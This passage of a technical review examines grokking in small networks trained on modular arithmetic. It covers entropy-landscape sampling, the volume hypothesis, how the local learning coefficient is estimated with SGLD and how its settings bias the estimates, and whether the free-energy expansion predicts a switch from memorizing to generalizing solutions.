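They also built an optimizer, WanD, that applies the sampling method using only the training loss. On addition, a network trained with WanD generalized almost as soon as it fit the training set, while its weight norm grew to about 175, so generalizing doesn't require the weights to shrink. However, WanD took about 2,000 steps to generalize, the same as AdamW, so it must have shortened the delay mostly by fitting the training set later. On x² + y, a mixture of WanD and AdamW generalized nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone, but the mixing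 proportions depended on test accuracy, which an ordinary optimizer can't use.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) argues for the opposite view, that grokking is an escape from a metastable (temporarily stable) regime. In this account, the loss surface curves more and more steeply around the training path during memorization, and the network generalizes when it escapes this regime.

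### Swapping weights to shorten the delay

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, looked for glassy behavior in training. They trained the transformer on x² + y modulo 67, with 30% of the table held out, in 20 runs of 10,000 epochs each. The distance the weights moved every 20 epochs fell from about 1 early in training to about 0.01 by epoch 100 and about 0.0001 by the end.

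They also copied networks at different times, added tiny random noise to each copy's weights, and continued training. Copies made at the start drifted apart, but copies made at epoch 100 or 1,000 stayed almost identical for a long time. This resembles aging in glasses, which *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) describes as relaxation that keeps slowing without reaching equilibrium in the time available.

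Researchers often speed up relaxation in simulations of glass by swapping the identities of particles. Chan and colleagues tried the equivalent on neural networks. Whenever a layer's path through weight space became nearly straight, they swapped the values of random pairs of weights in that layer, and undid the swap if it raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. The networks reached 99% test accuracy after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 with AdamW.

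Adding large Gaussian noise to the weights gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit doesn't depend on swapping. This doesn't settle whether there is a barrier, because noise would also help a network cross one. The paths give slightly more support to slow relaxation. They stayed nearly straight until after the network had generalized, which looks more like a steady drift than a random search that finally succeeds. But these networks trained on all their data at every step, with only a tiny amount of noise, added for measurement, and a path with little noise and small steps will look straight over 20 epochs anyway.

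The experiment does show that the delay depends heavily on how training moves through weight space. This is consistent with results from Gu and colleagues, who trained 30 networks on versions of addition modulo 97 with the symbols shuffled. The final accuracies were close to 100%, but the time of the transition varied, and the random seed of the optimization accounted for about 93% of that variance.

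### Whether training reaches equilibrium

A network with perfect test accuracy may still be far from typical of the weight settings that fit its data. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two transformers, each with about 215,000 weights, a weight norm of 30 and 100% test accuracy on addition modulo 67. One came from training with AdamW and the other from the high-entropy states found by Wang-Landau sampling. Both then continued training on their original 2,244 pairs plus 500 new examples with new symbols and random answers.

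Over ten random seeds, the AdamW network's test accuracy on addition had dropped to about 75% by the time the networks had memorized the new examples, while the sampled network's was still about 95%. When the new examples followed the rule x + y modulo 37 instead, the AdamW network kept about 97% accuracy and the sampled network almost 100%.

The weights differed greatly even before the new examples. The effective rank of a matrix measures how many independent directions it uses significantly. The matrix that computes attention queries had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the sampled one. This makes sense if much of the volume comes from weights that don't affect the answers, because a random sample gives those weights arbitrary values, whereas AdamW leaves them small or orderly.

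So the AdamW network had generalized without reaching equilibrium, contrary to the 2025 account, in which the network finally reaches it. This result is tentative because the study used only one starting network of each kind, and their training losses differed, at about 0.14 for AdamW and 0.37 for the sampled network. The sampler also used gradients from the held-out pairs, which AdamW never saw. In addition, fixing the norm at 30 removes grokking, so this AdamW network had learned addition in 120 epochs without the usual delay. If grokked networks behave the same way, relaxation may move them towards equilibrium, but test accuracy reaches 100% long before they reach it.

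### The volume hypothesis and the amount of data

The claim about volume is older than the glass analogy and isn't specific to grokking. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalize mainly because good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones, so almost any method that lowers the training loss will find them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes a strong version, in which training amounts to sampling from the posterior, from a weaker one that applies only to the choice between basins. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. If the sampled landscape is accurate, grokking is a clear counterexample to the strong version, since the network spends a long time at weights with little posterior mass.

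In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested how the hypothesis depends on the amount of data. Every weight in their image classifiers was either +1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks. They used a version of the Wang-Landau method to estimate how many of the networks that fit the training set have each test accuracy. A network drawn at random from those that fit would almost certainly have the most common accuracy. The results for the smallest of their three networks, on images of handwritten digits, were as follows.

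| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

They ran twelve such comparisons, covering three networks, two sets of images and two forms of gradient descent. The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all twelve, though it widened between 300 and 600 in four of them. It narrowed partly because both methods got closer to 100%. In the table, gradient descent makes 42% fewer errors than random sampling with 30 images and 54% fewer with 600, so its advantage grows by this measure.

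Training finds better-than-typical solutions in these classifiers, but a grokking network spends thousands of steps at worse-than-typical ones. Volume alone therefore isn't enough to predict which solutions training will find.

The results also show that the preference depends on sample size. With 30 images, nearly all the networks that fit the data generalize badly, and with 600 most of them do fairly well. "No switch of preference" can therefore apply only to a run with a fixed training set. As the training set grows, the typical solution may still change from memorizing to generalizing, either gradually or at a critical size. Pakman and colleagues can't tell which, because they sampled only three sizes and, at each, only a ten-point range of test accuracies around the peak. Answering this for modular addition would require sampling the entropy landscape at several training fractions around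 two fifths.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes how more data can change which solutions are preferred. A network trained on 60,000 digits also fits any small subset of them, but its basin in the subset's loss landscape is much smaller than that of a network trained on the subset alone. Adding data shrinks almost every basin, but the basins of solutions that generalize badly shrink faster, so those of solutions that generalize well become relatively large.

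The delay can also depend on the amount of data without any switch. In *How to explain grokking* (2024), the network moves randomly among weights with zero training loss until it reaches the generalizing region. The entropy of the region where it starts falls linearly as the training set grows, while the free energy of the generalizing region hardly changes. A rate formula from chemistry then implies that the delay grows exponentially as data are removed. This fits the steep dependence on data that Power and colleagues observed. But this explanation treats entropy as an obstacle to grokking, and the sampled landscape showed no such obstacle.

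### Volume and λ can disagree

None of these volumes is the local learning coefficient. For a single solution, taking logarithms of the volume formula that defines λ, without its logarithmic factor, gives

log V(ε) ≈ log c + λ log ε

λ is only the slope of this line, while the volume at a given tolerance also depends on c. Scherlis and Belrose make the same distinction when they explain why they estimate V rather than its rate of change. In a plot of entropy against log training loss, the height of the surface gives the volume. Its slope gives λ if the lowest possible loss is zero and the loss is small enough for the formula to hold.

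The total volume of a type of solution also depends on how many such solutions there are. Suppose there is one generalizing solution with λ = 10 and a million memorizing solutions with λ = 12, all with c = 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, the generalizing solution has a volume of 10⁻²⁰ and the memorizing solutions have a total volume of 10⁻¹⁸, a hundred times as much. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the generalizing solution has a hundred times the total volume of the memorizing ones. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) is right that lower λ means more volume as the tolerance goes to zero, but actual training losses may be too high for that limit to apply. The number of solutions enters the free-energy expansion through the constant term.

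Another measurement of volume during grokking shows the opposite trend from the entropy landscape. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on a third of an arithmetic table modulo 97. From a trained solution, they moved in 500 random directions, recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed 0.01, and calculated the basin's volume from these distances. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume shrank a great deal. It fell steadily, even while test accuracy was still flat.

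Both results could be right if generalizing basins are small but very numerous. Fan and colleagues offer this explanation for some of their other results on modular arithmetic, though they didn't count the basins. Their estimate could also be misleading, since it includes only weights that can be reached in a straight line from the solution. Scherlis and Belrose show that the basic form of this estimator usually underestimates volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because random directions miss the few in which the basin extends furthest. With a corrected estimator, they found that an image classifier trained to generalize badly had a smaller volume around it than a normal one. But they measured the region where the network's outputs stay nearly the same, while Fan and colleagues measured the region where its training loss stays low.

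## Measured coefficients of memorizing and generalizing solutions

The claim that memorizing solutions have the higher coefficient rests mainly on estimates. Nearly all of them use one method, which Lau and colleagues introduced together with the local coefficient. The method adds noise to the trained weights and records how much the training loss rises.

### How the estimator works

Start at a solution w* and draw weights from its neighbourhood with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)). The number β is an inverse temperature. When β is large the samples stay near the bottom of the basin, and when it is small they climb higher up the sides. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the volume with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The probability that a sample has excess loss ε is then proportional to

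ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Solving for λ gives the estimator, written with a hat:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If nβ is 160, for example, and the samples' loss is on average 0.5 higher than the solution's, then λ̂ = 80.

The estimated coefficient depends on β because the power law holds only for small excess losses. The theoretical choice is β = 1/log n, because Watanabe showed that the posterior average of nL_n then matches the two leading terms of the free energy, nL_n(w₀) + λ log n. With 1,124 training examples, this gives β = 0.142 and nβ = 160.

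The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. At each step the weights move by

−(η/2) [nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

where η is the step size and also the variance of the noise. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards lower loss. The second acts like a spring of strength γ that pulls them back towards w*. Without it, the chain of samples could wander into another basin and the estimate would no longer describe one solution. If w* isn't a minimum, the chain can also find weights with lower loss, and the estimate may even come out negative.

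A basin shaped like a quadratic bowl shows what the settings do. Take one direction in which the loss rises as hx²/2, where x is the distance from the solution and h is the curvature. Once the chain has settled, this direction contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to λ̂. Without the spring, every curved direction would contribute ½ and the total would be d/2, the value for a regular model. With the spring, a direction whose curvature is well below γ/(nβ) contributes almost nothing. In effect, λ̂ is a soft count of the directions in which the loss rises steeply, and the settings determine how steep is steep enough.

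This may explain an odd result from Lakkapragada, who fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. These are regular models, so λ should be about half the degree, but his estimates were lower and fell further when he restricted the inputs to a narrower interval. He suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a narrow interval, but two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the model is still regular. More likely, the estimator misses directions with very little curvature, which arise because changing the coefficient of a high power barely changes the output for inputs smaller than 1. He also used only 500 data points, so for the highest degrees the training loss is exactly flat in some directions.

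The estimator did better on linear networks of limited rank. For a rank-r map from 100 inputs to 100 outputs, the theoretical value is λ = −0.5r² + 100r. Lakkapragada's fitted curve was −0.429r² + 87.3r, so both coefficients were about 13–14% too small in magnitude. This is close for a model with thousands of effective dimensions, but the sampler can easily find all of the model's curved directions.

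### Why absolute values aren't comparable

The studies of modular addition used very different settings. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) estimated λ for small transformers while testing measures of degeneracy that take less compute. They set nβ to B/log B, where B is the batch size. This is about 82 for their training batch size of 512.

| Study | Modulus p | Step size η | nβ | γ | Sampling |
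|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | 53 | 0.0001 | 30 | 5 | 3 chains, each with 100 discarded steps and 600 draws |
| Lakkapragada | 53 | 0.003 | not given | 5 | 500 steps |
| Shirodkar and Narayanan | 97 | 0.001 | about 82 | 300 | 4 chains, each with 100 discarded steps and 100 draws, 10 steps apart |

The theoretical rule gives an nβ of 160 for Cullen and colleagues' training set and about 355 for Shirodkar and Narayanan's. Both studies therefore sampled at a much higher temperature than the rule gives, so their samples included weights with larger excess losses.

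The difference in γ matters more. By the formula for a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.43 to λ̂ at Cullen and colleagues' settings and 0.11 at Shirodkar and Narayanan's. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.19 and 0.013, respectively. The two settings could therefore give estimates for the same network that differ by a factor of 4 or 14, depending on which directions dominate.

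These figures also assume that the chain has had time to settle. In the quadratic bowl, the average excess loss takes about 1/(η(nβh + γ)) steps to approach its final value. For a curvature of 0.1, this is 1,250 steps at Cullen and colleagues' settings, which is longer than their whole chain if each draw is one step. A chain that is too short gives too low an estimate. At Shirodkar and Narayanan's settings the chain settles in about three steps, but only because the spring constant γ is so large.

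Cullen and colleagues say that the absolute values of their estimates are meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. They kept the settings fixed across runs and compared the estimates only with one another.

Shirodkar and Narayanan's check of their own procedure shows how large the effect can be. They trained three-layer linear networks, for which a formula by Miki Aoyagi gives λ = 200 once the hidden layers are wide enough. They estimated λ for the same networks with three sets of sampler settings. From the narrowest networks to the widest, the estimates ran from 3.7 to 6.7 with the first set, from 0.16 to 0.50 with the second, and from 0.014 to 0.081 with the third. They chose the third set by searching for the most consistent settings for each network, and they note that such a search favours strong springs, which confine the samples to too small a neighbourhood.

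The paper attributes the gap from 200 partly to the difference between one solution's coefficient and the whole model's. But the whole model's coefficient is the smallest among its best solutions, so the coefficient at any one of them could be above 200 but not below it. The sampler probably missed most of the directions that contribute to the coefficient. All three sets of settings ranked the networks in the same order, which gives some support for comparing estimates made with the same settings.

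The estimator can be accurate when its settings are tuned against known coefficients. Shirodkar and Narayanan tested it on 14 combinations of size and rank in a two-layer linear model, with known coefficients between 9 and 25. They chose settings, including γ = 5, to match the known values, and the estimates then averaged 99% of the correct values, ranging from 61% to 103%. The true coefficient of a network that has grokked modular addition is unknown, so the settings can't be tuned this way.

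### Modular addition compared with a random table

A team at a hackathon in Melbourne ran the first test on medium-sized networks in October 2023. The team trained networks with one hidden layer on modular addition and estimated λ for those that generalized, averaging five runs for each prime up to 53. Lakkapragada later used the same network design. To get memorizing solutions, the team trained the same kind of network on a random commutative operation, a table in which the answer for (a, b) is arbitrary except that it equals the answer for (b, a). The table has no other pattern to learn, so a network can only memorize it.

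For the generalizing networks, the estimate grew almost linearly with p, at about 8p. The team's theoretical minimum for a network of this design was 4p. One way to arrive at 4p is to count the coordinates needed by a single circuit that adds angles. It needs 2p to place each of the p inputs at a point in a plane, and 2p more to read off the p answers from another plane.

It isn't clear whether 8p refers to λ or 2λ. The write-up defines the learning coefficient as d in a volume law with exponent d/2, which makes it twice the λ of this report. By that definition, 8p means λ ≈ 4p, and the theoretical minimum is λ = 2p. But the team used the formula of Lau and colleagues, which gives λ itself, and the write-up doesn't mention doubling the result. If the team plotted the raw output, λ was about 8p, which is four times the theoretical minimum rather than twice. This doesn't affect the comparison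 between the two kinds of network, because any factor of two applies to both.

The team suggested that the gap arises because the trained networks need at least two circuits to reach such a low loss. Each trained network had at least four circuits. At p = 53 the number varied from four to seven, but the estimates stayed within about 10% of one another, even though more circuits use more weights. The product rule for coefficients may explain this. If any one intact circuit were enough, the loss would behave like a product with one factor per circuit, and its coefficient would be that of a single circuit, however many there were. If any two are enough, the coefficient is that of two circuits, or 8p in the team's units. This explanation is approximate, because networks with several circuits reach a much lower loss than it implies.

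For the networks that memorized, the estimate grew roughly with the square of p. Up to p = 25, it was close to a constant plus 0.8p², which is the number of training examples, since the team trained on 80% of each table. The quadratic fit got worse beyond p = 25, where the networks were too small to memorize the whole table with near-zero loss, because the number of weights grew with p while the number of examples grew with p². The team trusted the results most between p = 5 and p = 25, although the memorizing networks still had clearly higher estimates than the generalizing ones up to p = 40.

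If the constant is ignored, the ratio of the memorizing estimate to the generalizing one is 0.8p²/8p, or p/10. At p = 23, the only prime in both trusted ranges, the formulas give 184 for the generalizing network and 423 for the memorizing one. If these are values of 2λ, the coefficients differ by about 120, which at equal loss would favour the generalizing solution by a factor of roughly e^720. Extrapolating to p = 53 gives a ratio of 5.3, but no measurement supports it.

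The average rise in loss is λ̂/(nβ), so the estimate also shows how far the samples had moved from the trained solution. At p = 23 there are about 423 training examples. If the team used the theoretical β, as the write-up implies, the memorizing network's estimate of 423 means that its loss rose by log 423, or about 6.0. Guessing all 23 answers with equal probability gives a loss of only 3.1. If 423 is 2λ, the rise was 3.0, still about as bad as guessing. Either way, the noise had destroyed nearly everything the network had memorized. The generalizing network's loss rose by 2.6, or 1.3 if 184 is 2λ, so it kept some of its ability.

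This weakens the interpretation of 0.8p² as a count of memorized facts. A sampler that reduced every network to guessing would give λ̂ = n log p / log n. At these sizes, that is about half the number of examples, so it would also grow roughly with p². The random table also repeats most of its answers, because it is commutative. If the team drew the training examples from all p² ordered pairs, 80% of the table would contain only about 0.48p² separate answers. The match with 0.8p² could therefore be partly a coincidence.

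The ordering is more secure. At the same p and with the same design, noise damaged the memorizing networks more than the generalizing ones, as expected if fewer of the weights near a memorizing solution do almost as well. The main weakness of the comparison is that the two kinds of network learned different tables. In a grokking run, both solutions fit the same examples of modular addition. The memorizing one might use some of the pattern, so its coefficient could be well below that of a network that memorized random answers.

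### Before and after grokking in one network

Comparing a network with itself before and after it groks avoids this problem. Shirodkar and Narayanan did this with 30 transformers, trained with strong weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. All 30 grokked, at around step 6,000. They divided each network's training into three periods by its accuracy on unseen examples and calculated how much λ̂ changed in each.

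| Period | Modular addition | Sparse parity |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| During the rise in test accuracy | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Afterwards | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The second task, sparse parity, is to find which three of 30 signs determine the answer and multiply them. Each number in the table is the larger value divided by the smaller one, averaged over 30 runs, so a ratio of 4.0 could mean a rise or a fall.

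So λ̂ changed fourfold before grokking and by only about 2% while the networks learned to generalize. If a network moved from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one with a coefficient several times lower, we would expect the large change to occur while it learned to generalize. The early change may be a rise as the network fits its training examples. In that case the table shows no sign of the large drop that the basin account predicts, although a drop could have occurred before test accuracy started to improve.

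These settings could hide a difference between memorizing and generalizing solutions. With γ = 300 and nβ = 82, only directions with a curvature of about 4 or more contribute much to the estimate, so a difference in flatter directions would hardly register. The samples may also have strayed too far from the solution. In a related set of runs, grokked transformers of the same width had an average λ̂ of 666. If nβ was 82 there too, the loss rose by about 8 on average, while guessing uniformly among 97 answers gives a loss of only 4.6. Sampling that raises the loss this much may be unable to detect whether the network had memorized or generalized. The average of 666 is fairly close to the hackathon's 8p, which is 776 at p = 97, but the settings differ too much for the agreement to mean much.

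Too few samples are probably not the problem. Shirodkar and Narayanan repeated the estimate for five networks with about nine times as many steps. The spread within each network's estimate fell from 15.9 to 10.6, while the spread between networks barely changed, from 80.1 to 75.9. Estimates for networks that differ only in their random seed thus vary by about 12%, several times the average change during grokking. However, a longer chain doesn't correct for too strong a pull toward the trained weights.

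Other measures of complexity match the expected direction better. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that indicators of geometric and algorithmic complexity drop together when networks grok modular arithmetic, and suggests that the delay before generalization may be a long stretch of high-complexity memorization. This supports the general idea that the network gets simpler, but it is weaker support for the free-energy account, which requires λ itself to fall.

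### A memorizing network with a lower coefficient

Lakkapragada found the opposite result in one case, where the memorizing model had the lower estimated coefficient. He fitted a sine-type curve with two models, treating a wide ReLU network as the memorizer and a linear regression on sines and cosines as the generalizer. He mentions the result only in a footnote and gives no data, but it makes sense in theory. The regression is a regular model, so its λ is half the number of sines and cosines it uses, while a wide network can have a vast number of directions in parameter space that hardly affect its output.

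Like Lau and colleagues' lookup table, the result is a good counterexample to the general rule that memorizing solutions have a higher λ than generalizing ones. It is weaker evidence about grokking, because the two solutions belonged to different models and so had different symmetries.

Theory also doesn't settle which solution has the lower coefficient when both are in the same network. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for their network, which has K hidden units with quadratic activations. They put λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK for the memorizing solution, and at ½K(3p − 1) for the generalizing one, because each hidden unit adds 3p weights and rescaling removes one direction. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing coefficient is between about 2,780 and 27,140, and the generalizing one is 80,896.

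The formulas for the two coefficients are not directly comparable, because the memorizing one holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights, while the generalizing one counts both layers. Taken literally, they give the generalizing solution a much higher coefficient, the opposite of what Cullen and colleagues conclude from their estimates. Letting the first layer vary could raise the memorizing coefficient considerably.

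The value of 80,896 also can't apply to the training loss in their main experiment. The network has 53 outputs for each of the 1,124 training examples, or 59,572 in all. At a smooth solution of the kind the formula assumes, the loss can't rise quadratically in more than 59,572 independent directions, so λ can be at most half that, 29,786. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a generic reference value and warn that trained networks may have lower coefficients. The formula is therefore of little use for comparing the memorizing and generalizing solutions.

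### Whether wider networks have higher coefficients

If networks of every width learned the same addition algorithm and left their spare units unused, λ should hardly depend on width. The hackathon results were close to this, with only slightly higher estimates for the largest network than for the smallest, even though it had more than three times as many weights. But in the quadratic networks of Cullen and colleagues, the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalized.

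Shirodkar and Narayanan's transformers also showed no upward trend with width. The average estimates were 821, 517, 666 and 627 for widths of 32, 64, 128 and 256. The first two aren't directly comparable with the others because the sampler used a stronger spring and smaller steps at those widths. The last two used the same settings, and doubling the width from 128 to 256 made little difference.

Cullen and colleagues take the growth in their networks as a sign that the wider ones use their extra units, rather than learning a small solution and leaving the rest idle. This is plausible because their weight decay was only 0.00001, which put little pressure on the networks to remove units they didn't need. The transformers had a weight decay of 1.0, which tends to shrink any weights that don't reduce the loss.

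The loss function may matter too. With squared error, any change in an output away from its target raises the loss. With cross-entropy, which the transformers used, fairly large changes in the outputs can have little effect on the loss once the network gives the right answer a very high probability. Extra units could then act as backups, as the extra circuits seem to do in the hackathon's networks, and add little to λ.

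But the proportional growth could also come from the sampler. SGLD adds noise to every weight, and before the chain settles, the average rise in loss is roughly proportional to the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If every extra hidden unit adds a similar amount of curvature, this sum grows with width, whether or not the extra units change λ. Cullen and colleagues' chains are short enough that this could have happened. Running longer chains on the same networks would test this explanation, and retraining the networks with stronger weight decay would show whether the extra units are needed.

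## Whether the free-energy formula allows a switch from memorizing to generalizing

Most of the estimates give generalizing solutions a lower λ than memorizing ones. This fits the idea that a network gets simpler when it groks, but it is hard to reconcile with the posterior switching from memorizing to generalizing at a critical sample size. According to the equation for that sample size, a phase with lower loss can overtake another as n grows only if it has the higher λ.

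### The sign problem

Let ΔL be the generalizing solution's loss minus the memorizing solution's, and let Δλ be the same difference in the local learning coefficient. If the constants match, the free energies differ by nΔL + Δλ log n. Once n is above about 2, the signs of ΔL and Δλ determine which switches between the two solutions are possible.

| Generalizing solution's loss | Its λ | Lower free energy as n grows |
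|---|---|---|
| lower | higher | memorizing, then generalizing |
| lower | lower | generalizing throughout |
| equal | lower | generalizing throughout |
| higher | lower | generalizing, then memorizing |

The free-energy explanation of grokking requires a switch from memorizing to generalizing, which happens only if the generalizing solution has the higher λ. In most measurements, it has the lower λ. Chen and colleagues point out that there can be no transition from one phase to another with a lower loss, λ and constant term, because the second phase has the lower free energy at every n.

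Comparing training losses, as Cullen and colleagues do, doesn't make the formula predict a switch. Both solutions fit the training set, so their free energies differ only by Δλ log n. At p = 23, the hackathon's formulas gave learning coefficients of 184 for generalizing networks and 423 for memorizing ones. The gap in favour of generalizing is then 239 log n, which grows from 550 at n = 10 to 1,445 at n = 423 but never changes sign.

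There is good evidence for the opposite switch, from generalizing to memorizing. The transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained switched from ridge regression to a memorizing method with lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a similar Bayesian account, in which the memorizing predictor almost always has lower training loss and eventually replaces the generalizing one, despite being more complex. Wider networks memorized more, which the Bayesian model represents as a weaker penalty on complexity.

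### A memorizing cost that grows with the data

The sign argument holds λ fixed while n grows. This is an odd assumption for a memorizing solution, since a network that memorizes 500 entries has to store more than one that memorizes 400. The hackathon's estimates for memorizing networks were close to the number of training examples, apart from a constant, while those for generalizing networks were about 8p. So suppose that λ is n for the memorizing solution and 8p for the generalizing one. With equal training losses and constants, the free energies differ by

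(8p − n) log n

which changes sign at n = 8p. For p = 53, this is n = 424, or about 15% of the 2,809 pairs. Memorizing has the lower free energy below 424 and generalizing has it above. If the hackathon's figures are values of 2λ, both coefficients halve and the crossing stays where it is.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dmitry Vaintrob arrives at the same kind of threshold without the asymptotic formula. He treats a program as a collection of circuits, each of which adds some accuracy and some complexity. Memorizing a single example is always possible, and with D examples it adds 1/D to accuracy and a fixed amount to complexity. A more general circuit is worth having only if it adds more accuracy per unit of complexity than memorizing does. A rule for regular French verbs, for instance, has to replace enough separate entries to make up for its own complexity. If a circuit for modular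 addition takes 8p units of complexity and memorizing takes one unit per example, the circuit adds more accuracy per unit once D exceeds 8p. Vaintrob ignores logarithmic factors and measures complexity by program size, so his post supports the form of the argument more than the number 424.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also switch from memorizing to generalizing. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) derives, without using λ, a critical amount of data D_c below which its Bayesian models memorize and above which they generalize. The natural logarithm of D_c equals a mutual information I, which depends on how much of the noisy image the model observes. If I is 10, for example, D_c is about 22,000.

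For modular addition, the crossing at 424 depends on generous assumptions. The hackathon team always trained on 80% of the table, so its estimates show how λ changes with p, but not how it changes with n at a fixed p. The memorizing networks had also learned random tables, and a network might memorize sums with a lower λ.

The predicted threshold also doesn't match the one in trained networks. The formula's 8p examples make up 8/p of the table, which is 15% at p = 53, 8% at p = 97 and 2% at p = 397. Bi and colleagues found a boundary at about two fifths of the table that hardly moved as p increased. But they stopped training after 40,000 steps, so their boundary may show how much data a network needs to generalize in that time, while the posterior could favour generalizing with much less. Zhang and colleagues' entropy landscape is consistent with this, since generalizing weights already filled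 most of the low-loss volume with half the table as training data. In a typical grokking run with 1,124 examples, the formula already favours generalizing by about 4,900, or half that if the coefficients halve, so the switch during the run can't be the crossing that the formula predicts.

There is also a mathematical problem. Watanabe's expansion describes a fixed solution as n goes to infinity, whereas here the memorizing solution changes with every example. The terms that the expansion treats as constant can then grow too. In a quadratic bowl with a standard normal prior, a direction with curvature h contributes

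½ log n + ½ log h + ½w²

to the free energy, where w is the solution's coordinate in that direction. A solution with λ = n has 2n such directions, so the last two terms add up to something roughly proportional to n. At n = 424 the first term is about 3.0, and a curvature of 0.01 takes away 2.3 of it. Suppose the generalizing solution has curvature 1 in every direction and the w² terms are negligible. If the memorizing solution's curvatures are 7.4 times smaller, the crossing moves to n = 616, and if they are 7.4 times larger, it moves to n = 315. The figure of 424 is at best an order of magnitude.

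### What each new example costs

An exact identity avoids the expansion altogether. For any fixed region U of weight space, a new example multiplies Z_n(U) by the average probability that weights drawn from the region's posterior give to the correct answer. Therefore

F_{n+1}(U) − F_n(U) = −log (average probability of the correct new answer)

Let U contain all the weights that can memorize but don't implement addition. U has to include networks that memorize many different tables, because weights that fit the first 424 examples will usually get the 425th wrong. If these networks' predictions for the unseen entries vary as much as random guesses would, their average probability for the right answer is about 1/53. Each new example then adds about log 53, or 3.97, to U's free energy. The generalizing region gives the right answers to new examples a high probability, so its free energy soon rises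 much more slowly, by about λ/n per example.

Bayesian inference can therefore switch from memorizing to generalizing. If generalizing weights are rare enough under the prior, the memorizing region has lower free energy at first, but its free energy rises faster with more data and eventually exceeds that of the generalizing region. The switch depends on how badly memorizing networks predict unseen pairs. Their local learning coefficient doesn't enter the calculation, and the generalizing solution doesn't need to have a higher one.

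The identity can also be used to check the assumption that λ = n. The term n log n rises by about 7.1 per example at n = 424, so memorizing networks would have to predict new answers much worse than random guessing. With λ = n/2 the rise is 3.5, which is close to 3.97. This makes it more plausible that the hackathon's figures are values of 2λ, although the sampler's errors could have a similar effect.

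### Constants and the prior

Another way to get a switch is to keep both coefficients fixed and let the lower-order terms decide. Carroll and colleagues suggest this for grokking. At equal training loss, the two free energies cross at

n = exp(−Δc/Δλ)

When Δλ is negative, Δc must be positive, meaning that the generalizing solution has the larger constant. Memorizing then has the lower free energy at small n, until the difference in the λ log n terms outweighs the difference in constants. The value of n at which this happens is very sensitive to the constants. It is 148 if the ratio −Δc/Δλ is 5, 403 if it is 6 and 1,097 if it is 7.

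The constants would also have to be large. For p = 23, where the coefficients differ by 239, a crossing at 40% of the table (n = 212) requires a Δc of about 1,280, or about 640 if the figures are values of 2λ. The constants would have to create this crossing, because the leading terms don't give one. In the toy model of superposition, the leading terms already gave a crossing between the 4⁺-gon and the 5-gon. The prior contributed only 1.6 to Δc, which moved that crossing from n = 327 to n = 380.

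The prior is unlikely to produce such a difference. With a standard normal prior, the generalizing solution's squared weight norm would have to exceed the memorizing solution's by 2,560, or by 1,280 with the smaller coefficients. Gu and colleagues proved that, for large addition tables, the smallest-norm solutions get nearly all unseen entries right, so a prior that favours small weights will often favour generalizing.

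The number of memorizing solutions is a better candidate. If n entries of the table are fixed, there are 53^(2,809 − n) ways to fill in the rest, and only one of them is addition. If the network can represent all these tables about equally easily, memorizing solutions far outnumber generalizing ones when n is small. But each new example rules out 52 of every 53 remaining tables, which adds 3.97 to the free energy of the memorizing region, the same amount per example as in the exact identity. The total increase is proportional to n, which grows faster than log n, so it isn't a lower-order term.

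A crossing that depends on the constants is also hard to trust unless someone checks it by sampling the posterior, as Chen and colleagues did for the polygons.

### Whether a memorizing solution has a coefficient

All of this assumes that a memorizing solution has a λ, which requires it to be a local minimum of the population loss, here the average loss over the whole table. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which restates the trade-off between loss and complexity, also assumes that both competing solutions are such minima. But a memorizing solution gets most of the unseen pairs wrong, and some small change to the weights will usually improve those answers without making the training answers noticeably worse.

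A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the population loss near the solution is L = w, for w between −1 and 1, and the solution is at w = 0. The weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε are those between −1 and ε. Their total length is 1 + ε, which goes to 1 rather than zero as ε goes to zero, so the formula that defines λ would give an exponent of zero. The exponent is zero because half of the nearby weights have lower loss than the solution, regardless of how complicated the memorized function is.

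Chen and colleagues require every phase to have a point in its interior that minimizes the population loss over that phase. If the loss keeps falling towards the edge of the memorizing region, the region isn't a phase in their sense and the expansion doesn't apply to it.

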